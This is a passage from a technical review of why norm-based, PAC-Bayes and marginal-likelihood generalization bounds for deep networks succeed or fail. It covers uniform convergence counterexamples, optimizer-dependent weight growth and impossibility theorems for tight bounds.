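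As the number of training images n increased, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. The two spectrally normalized margin bounds from 2017 divide such norms by √n, but together the norms grew faster than √n, so both bounds rose as n^0.68. Ten times more data would cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of 4.8. A VC bound falls with more data, because the parameter count stays fixed while √n grows.

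The growth depends on how the network is trained:

| Setting | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 1, depth five | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Batch size 1, one hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.07) | n^(−0.35) |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |

With batches of 32 images, the bounds moved in the same direction as the test error, but only about half as fast. The most dramatic result came from a batch size of 1, which few people use for training. On 16,384 images, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that smaller batches make the updates noisier, which carries the weights further from their starting point. Consistent with this, two runs on the same images in a different order ended with weights further apart when there were more images.

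The median margin grew only as n^0.2, too slowly to offset the larger norms, so the bounds that used it still rose as n^0.48. Using the median margin also meant counting half of the training images as mistakes.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all of these bounds. They construct a two-class task for a linear classifier to show how the technique can fail.

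Each input has two parts. The first few coordinates carry the signal and equal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise, unrelated to the label, with a squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and training adds y times the input for each of the n examples. The classifier's score, multiplied by the true label, then works out as follows:

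1. The signal contributes 4 on every example, old or new.
2. On a new example, the noise contributes a random amount centred on zero. If D is 1,000 times n, its standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is wrong only about 0.004% of the time.
3. On a training example, the weights contain a copy of that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
4. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, that 32 becomes −32. The total is about −28, and the classifier gets all of these altered examples wrong.

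Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the altered dataset is exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound must limit the difference between true error and sample error for every classifier in the class, on all but a fraction δ of the possible datasets. Each altered dataset is also an ordinary training set, and for δ up to 1/4, any choice of exclusions leaves at least one dataset and its altered version both included. The classifier trained on that dataset has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the altered version, so the bound must be close to 100%.

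Even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with a true error below some small ε, the theorem shows that the bound is still at least 1 − ε.

The example also reproduces the growth of norms. The weight vector has a length of about 6√n, mostly from accumulated noise that contributes almost nothing to the score on new data. Inputs have a length of about 5.7 and training margins are about 36, so the standard margin-based bound for linear predictors is 5.7 × 6√n/(36√n), or about 0.94 for any number of examples n.

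Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behavior in a trained ReLU network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Test error fell as about n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The moved points were as likely a training set as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them, even when there were about 60,000. Its decision boundary bent around the training points in a way that rarely affected new ones.

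One conjecture is that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple overall but has microscopic irregularities. Bounds for compressed or randomized networks may work better because compression and noise remove these irregularities.

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which also restrict how far the sample error can exceed the true error. In the example, the classifier does worse on the altered dataset than on new data, which a generalization guarantee does not need to rule out. A purely one-sided bound could avoid the problem, but existing tools are not one-sided, and the paper shows that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* also acknowledges that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

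The example is also consistent with the classical theorem linking learnability to uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for a class to be learnable and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

### Replies to the counterexample

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the technique fails for the trained classifier and apply it to a similar classifier instead, which they call a surrogate. The generalization gap of the trained classifier is the sum of three parts:

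- the trained classifier's true error minus the surrogate's
- the surrogate's own generalization gap
- the surrogate's training error minus the trained classifier's

Uniform convergence has to control only the second part. Other arguments can handle the rest.

Their main example resembles the one above. Inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the label records whether at most half of the bits are 1. The classifier is correct on every input except the bit-flipped copies of training inputs, which it misclassifies unless they are also in the training set. With 40 bits and 1,000 examples, its true error is at most about one in a billion. But it misclassifies nearly the whole flipped training set, so uniform convergence fails.

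The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. This leaves the average true error unchanged, but the surrogate misclassifies a flipped training input only about once in 2^k attempts. For 40 bits, 1,000 examples and k = 20, the theorem limits the original classifier's expected gap to about 0.7%. This bound is far above the true value but still informative, and the argument for it relies mostly on uniform convergence.

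Negrea and colleagues treat linear regression with more features than examples in a similar way. The trained predictor is the smallest-norm exact fit to noisy labels, and the surrogate is fitted the same way to the labels without the noise. A corrected version of the paper assumes the same conditions on the features as earlier work by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, who bounded the error directly.

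*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that these replies need either a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem. The surrogate is a fit to noise-free labels, which nobody can compute from noisy training data, so it can support a proof but can't be used to rank networks. The replies defend uniform convergence as a proof technique without justifying the norm of the trained weights as a complexity measure.

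### Growth after interpolation

Weights can also grow when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, because larger scores still lower the cross-entropy loss without changing any decision. In a two-class problem, for example, raising a margin from 5 to 10 reduces the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005.

Zhang and Louis tracked the path norm and test error of a ResNet-50 as it trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. Using SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the network interpolated after about 27 epochs. Its path norm was about 500 and then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after the network interpolated at epoch 114. Test error stayed on a similar scale throughout.

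Larger scores can't fully explain the growth in the path norm, because the margin would then have grown with it and the ratio of path norm to margin would have stayed flat. With Adam, that ratio rose too. The inverse margin fell early and then stayed near a floor with both optimizers, so much of the path norm's growth must have come from weight changes that barely affected the scores. Frobenius distances from initialization also kept growing with Adam but levelled off with SGD.

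Drift of this kind can't explain all of the growth with sample size n either. Nagarajan and Kolter repeated their experiment with squared loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance from initialization. The distance from initialization still grew as n^0.35, while the test loss fell as n^(−0.38).

### Changing the optimizer or the learning rate

The largest changes appeared when Zhang and Louis varied the optimizer and its learning rate. They trained the ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 FashionMNIST images, without early stopping.

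| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm with few images | As images are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error barely differed between the three. Their path norm is divided by √n, but this accounts for only a 22-fold fall between 100 and 50,000 images. The steep falls also contrast with the MNIST experiments, where norms rose with n. So norms have no fixed relationship to sample size that a theorist could correct for.

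Linear regression with more features than examples may explain why. Many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the training method determines which one we get. Suppose it selects the one with the smallest sum of |w_i|^p, for some p above 1 and up to 2, and we measure that vector with a different norm, the r-th root of the sum of |w_i|^r. Zhang and Louis cite their earlier result that, as the number of examples n grows, this norm keeps changing in one direction if r < 2(p − 1) and levels off if r > 2(p − 1).

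When r = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum keeps changing if p = 2, where the threshold is 2, but levels off if p = 1.2, where the threshold is 0.4. We measure the same norm in both cases, but its learning curve depends on which solution training tends to find. Adam and SGD may tend to find different solutions, so changing the optimizer could act like changing p. This is only an analogy, because the ResNet experiments do not identify which solutions each optimizer tends to find.

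Zhang and Louis trained networks with seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules, using eight random seeds for each combination. They compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and dataset and whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, and took the median difference in the logarithm of each measure. The table lists these differences as factors, so a factor of 2 means that one network's value is typically twice the other's.

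| Measure | Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, FashionMNIST | Median of six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius-to-spectral ratio | 1.07 | 1.4 | 1.14 |
| Inverse margin | 1.12 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, from the origin | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | 38 | about 10^33 | about 10^28 |

The typical factor of 4.8 for the ResNet-50's path norm is much less worrying than the millionfold difference in the learning curves. Those curves came from networks trained without early stopping, and the difference was largest at small sample sizes.

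The scores also exaggerate the differences between families. Squaring a measure doubles its score on the logarithmic scale but does not change how it ranks networks. A product over dozens of layers has a huge score because it multiplies many modest changes. For the 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the spectral product changed by a factor of about 10^70, which is less than a fourfold change per layer. A measure with a low score can still be useless, as the parameter count is. Ranking depends on whether these swings are large compared with how much the measure responds to real differences in test error, and the scores do not measure that.

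### Inflating the weights without changing the network

Two networks trained with different optimizers may compute different functions even when their test error is equal, which could explain why their norm or margin measures differ. Zhang and Louis ruled out this explanation by enlarging a network's weights while keeping every prediction the same.

The method relies on normalization, which can make a network scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a constant c does not change its function. If the weights are ten times larger, a change of fixed size alters their direction by only a tenth as much, so the gradient is a tenth as large. To follow the same path in function space, the larger network must take steps ten times as large with these smaller gradients, so its learning rate must be 100 times higher, or c² times in general.

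Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora had used this property in 2019 to design exponentially growing learning rates. The theorem by Zhang and Louis gives an exact version for SGD with momentum and weight decay. Take a run with a fixed learning rate η₀, and choose a number α slightly below 1, within a range set by the hyperparameters. A second run uses the learning rate

η_t = η₀ · α^(−2t−1)

at step t, with a matching schedule for weight decay. After t steps its weights are α^(−t) times those of the first run, and the two networks make identical predictions at every step. If the factor is 1.001 per step, the weights are about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps.

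One experiment used a fully connected network, trained on MNIST, that normalizes each hidden layer. Increasing the growth factor raised the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed close to 10%, with and without weight decay.

This is the clearest evidence that these measures can change for reasons unrelated to generalization. It is also the easiest failure to repair. Jiang and colleagues folded the normalization into the weights, which divides each layer by the typical size of its outputs. That size grows with the weights, so dividing by it should cancel this inflation almost completely. The measures that exploded evidently lacked such a correction.

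### Measures that miss the difficulty of the data

PAC-Bayes measures respond less to the optimizer than the path norm does, but Zhang and Louis found a different weakness. They trained a ResNet-50 with fixed hyperparameters on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was lowest on MNIST, where it also fell fastest with more data, and highest on CIFAR-10. The PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value on all three datasets at every sample size, whether the optimizer was Adam or SGD. It is

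√((‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10)/n),

where σ is the amount of noise in the weights that the network tolerates. The dataset can affect this formula only through the norm and σ, and any differences there did not reflect the difficulty of the task.

The measures did not respond consistently to corrupted labels. On 10,000 FashionMNIST images sorted into two classes, the PAC-Bayes measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with Adam as the share of wrong labels increased, but stayed between 12 and 13 with SGD. Switching optimizers changed the measure more than corrupting the labels did. With SGD, the path norm fell as the labels got worse at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at a learning rate of 0.1. Higher norms for random labels in earlier experiments had counted as evidence in the norms' favour, but that result evidently depends on the training settings.

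### The marginal-likelihood bound

Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a bound that ignores the trained weights. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, consider the functions a network computes when its weights are drawn at random, before any training. Let P be the probability that such a random network labels all n training examples correctly. In Bayesian statistics this is the marginal likelihood of the data. For a two-class problem, their theorem limits the error ε by

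−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1),

where δ and γ are the permitted chances of failure over the draw of the data and the draw of the function.

Suppose there are 10,000 training images and P is 10^(−400). With δ = γ = 0.05, the limit on the error is about 9%. If the labels are random and random networks produce every labeling equally often, P is 2^(−10,000) and the limit is 50%, the same as guessing. Here log₂(1/P) has the same role as the number of bits in the compression bounds, so simple patterns that random networks often produce have short descriptions.

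Many weight settings compute the same function, so a PAC-Bayes bound on weights penalizes differences that have no effect on predictions. A bound on functions avoids this, and the divergence between two distributions over functions is provably never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was nonvacuous, tracked the fall in error with sample size, and reflected differences between architectures, such as the choice of pooling method. In the later study it also ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly. When Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of all MNIST images in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network, test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14%. When they shuffled each image independently,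 which destroyed the pattern, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53%.

The bound does not depend on the optimizer, the learning rate or the length of training, so it passes every stability test but can't be used to explain why one training method generalizes better than another. It also doesn't capture the effect of width. Computing P requires approximating the network by a Gaussian process, the infinite-width limit, which leaves out feature learning, the way training reshapes a network's internal representations. The theorem applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data. SGD does not draw functions this way, although Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which the two procedures gave similar results.

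This bound and the norm measures fail in opposite ways. The bound works for comparing datasets and architectures, but most of the tests in the 2020 comparisons involved hyperparameters whose effects it does not capture.

### What might rescue norm measures

Different optimizers find different solutions, so a defender of norm measures can argue that the measures should be sensitive to the optimizer. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes in a way that matters, but they object to large swings when test error stays the same. They propose comparing networks at matched points in training, such as the first epoch with perfect training accuracy.

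Better invariances could remove some of the swings. The path norm is already unchanged by rescaling individual hidden units, so this invariance alone is not enough. A measure for modern networks should also not depend on any scale that normalization cancels. The Frobenius-to-spectral ratio meets this requirement for each layer, because multiplying a weight matrix by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. It was among the most stable measures in the table, but it would still need a correction for depth, since it had the wrong sign for depth in the 40-measure comparison.

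Another option is to control how the networks are trained. With larger batches, the 2017 bounds fell slowly as sample size increased, instead of growing. In the robustness study by Dziugaite and colleagues, who used one optimizer and no dropout, most norm measures correctly predicted the effect of more data. Valle-Pérez and Louis take this as a sign that better bounds may be provable. However, a norm that works under such controls can compare only networks trained in much the same way.

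The linear counterexample suggests a more ambitious repair, which is to measure only the part of the weights that affects predictions on new data. This is easy in the example because we know which coordinates carry the signal. The weights on the other coordinates are noise, and discarding them leaves a small classifier with a good bound. Nobody has a general way to separate signal from noise in the weights of a deep network, though pruning and compression may do so approximately.

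### Limits on tight bounds

Better invariances alone would not produce a bound close to the true error. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, 2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained classifier can be uniformly tight when the class of possible classifiers is too rich for the amount of data.

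Suppose that the class has VC dimension d and that there are at most d/2 training examples. Then any estimate of the error must be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more in a large share of cases. The reason is easiest to see with d points that the class can label in every possible way:

1. Choose the true labeling at random and reveal the labels of half the points.
2. One algorithm happens to output the true labeling. Its error is zero.
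3. Another algorithm outputs an arbitrary labeling that fits the revealed half. It is wrong on about half of the remaining points, so its error is about 25%.
4. Both classifiers fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the data shows which is which. An estimate within 12.5 points of one error is at least 12.5 points from the other.

Knowing which algorithm was used helps to estimate its error in some cases, but a second theorem shows that it can't help in all of them. If an algorithm learns some part of a rich class well, no estimate of its error can be tight for every distribution. One example is an 11-class problem that uses linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11. The algorithms favour some of these functions and make no errors when the true function is one of them. Otherwise they may choose a wrong function, with an error of 91%. A small training set is often not enough to tell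 these cases apart, so any estimate misses the true error by at least 45 points with a probability above 40%, which is little better than guessing 0 or 91% at random.

These results go further than the counterexample to uniform convergence, because they apply to bounds proved by any method. But they depend on distributions in which labels can be unrelated to images, and nobody expects a network to generalize on those. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that researchers should state a bound's assumptions, either by naming the distributions for which it is tight or by restricting the algorithm. They think their first theorem covers most norm, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds, but acknowledge that other researchers may disagree or may not consider uniform tightness important.

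The theorems restrict measures that only rank networks less than they restrict tight bounds, because a ranking measure need not be close to the true error. Ranking still requires assumptions. In the random-labeling example, no measure could reliably distinguish the true labeling from another exact fit, so none could reliably rank the two classifiers. But the assumptions can be much weaker than those for a tight bound. Lower values only need to go with smaller generalization gaps among networks trained by ordinary methods on natural data, which experiments can test.
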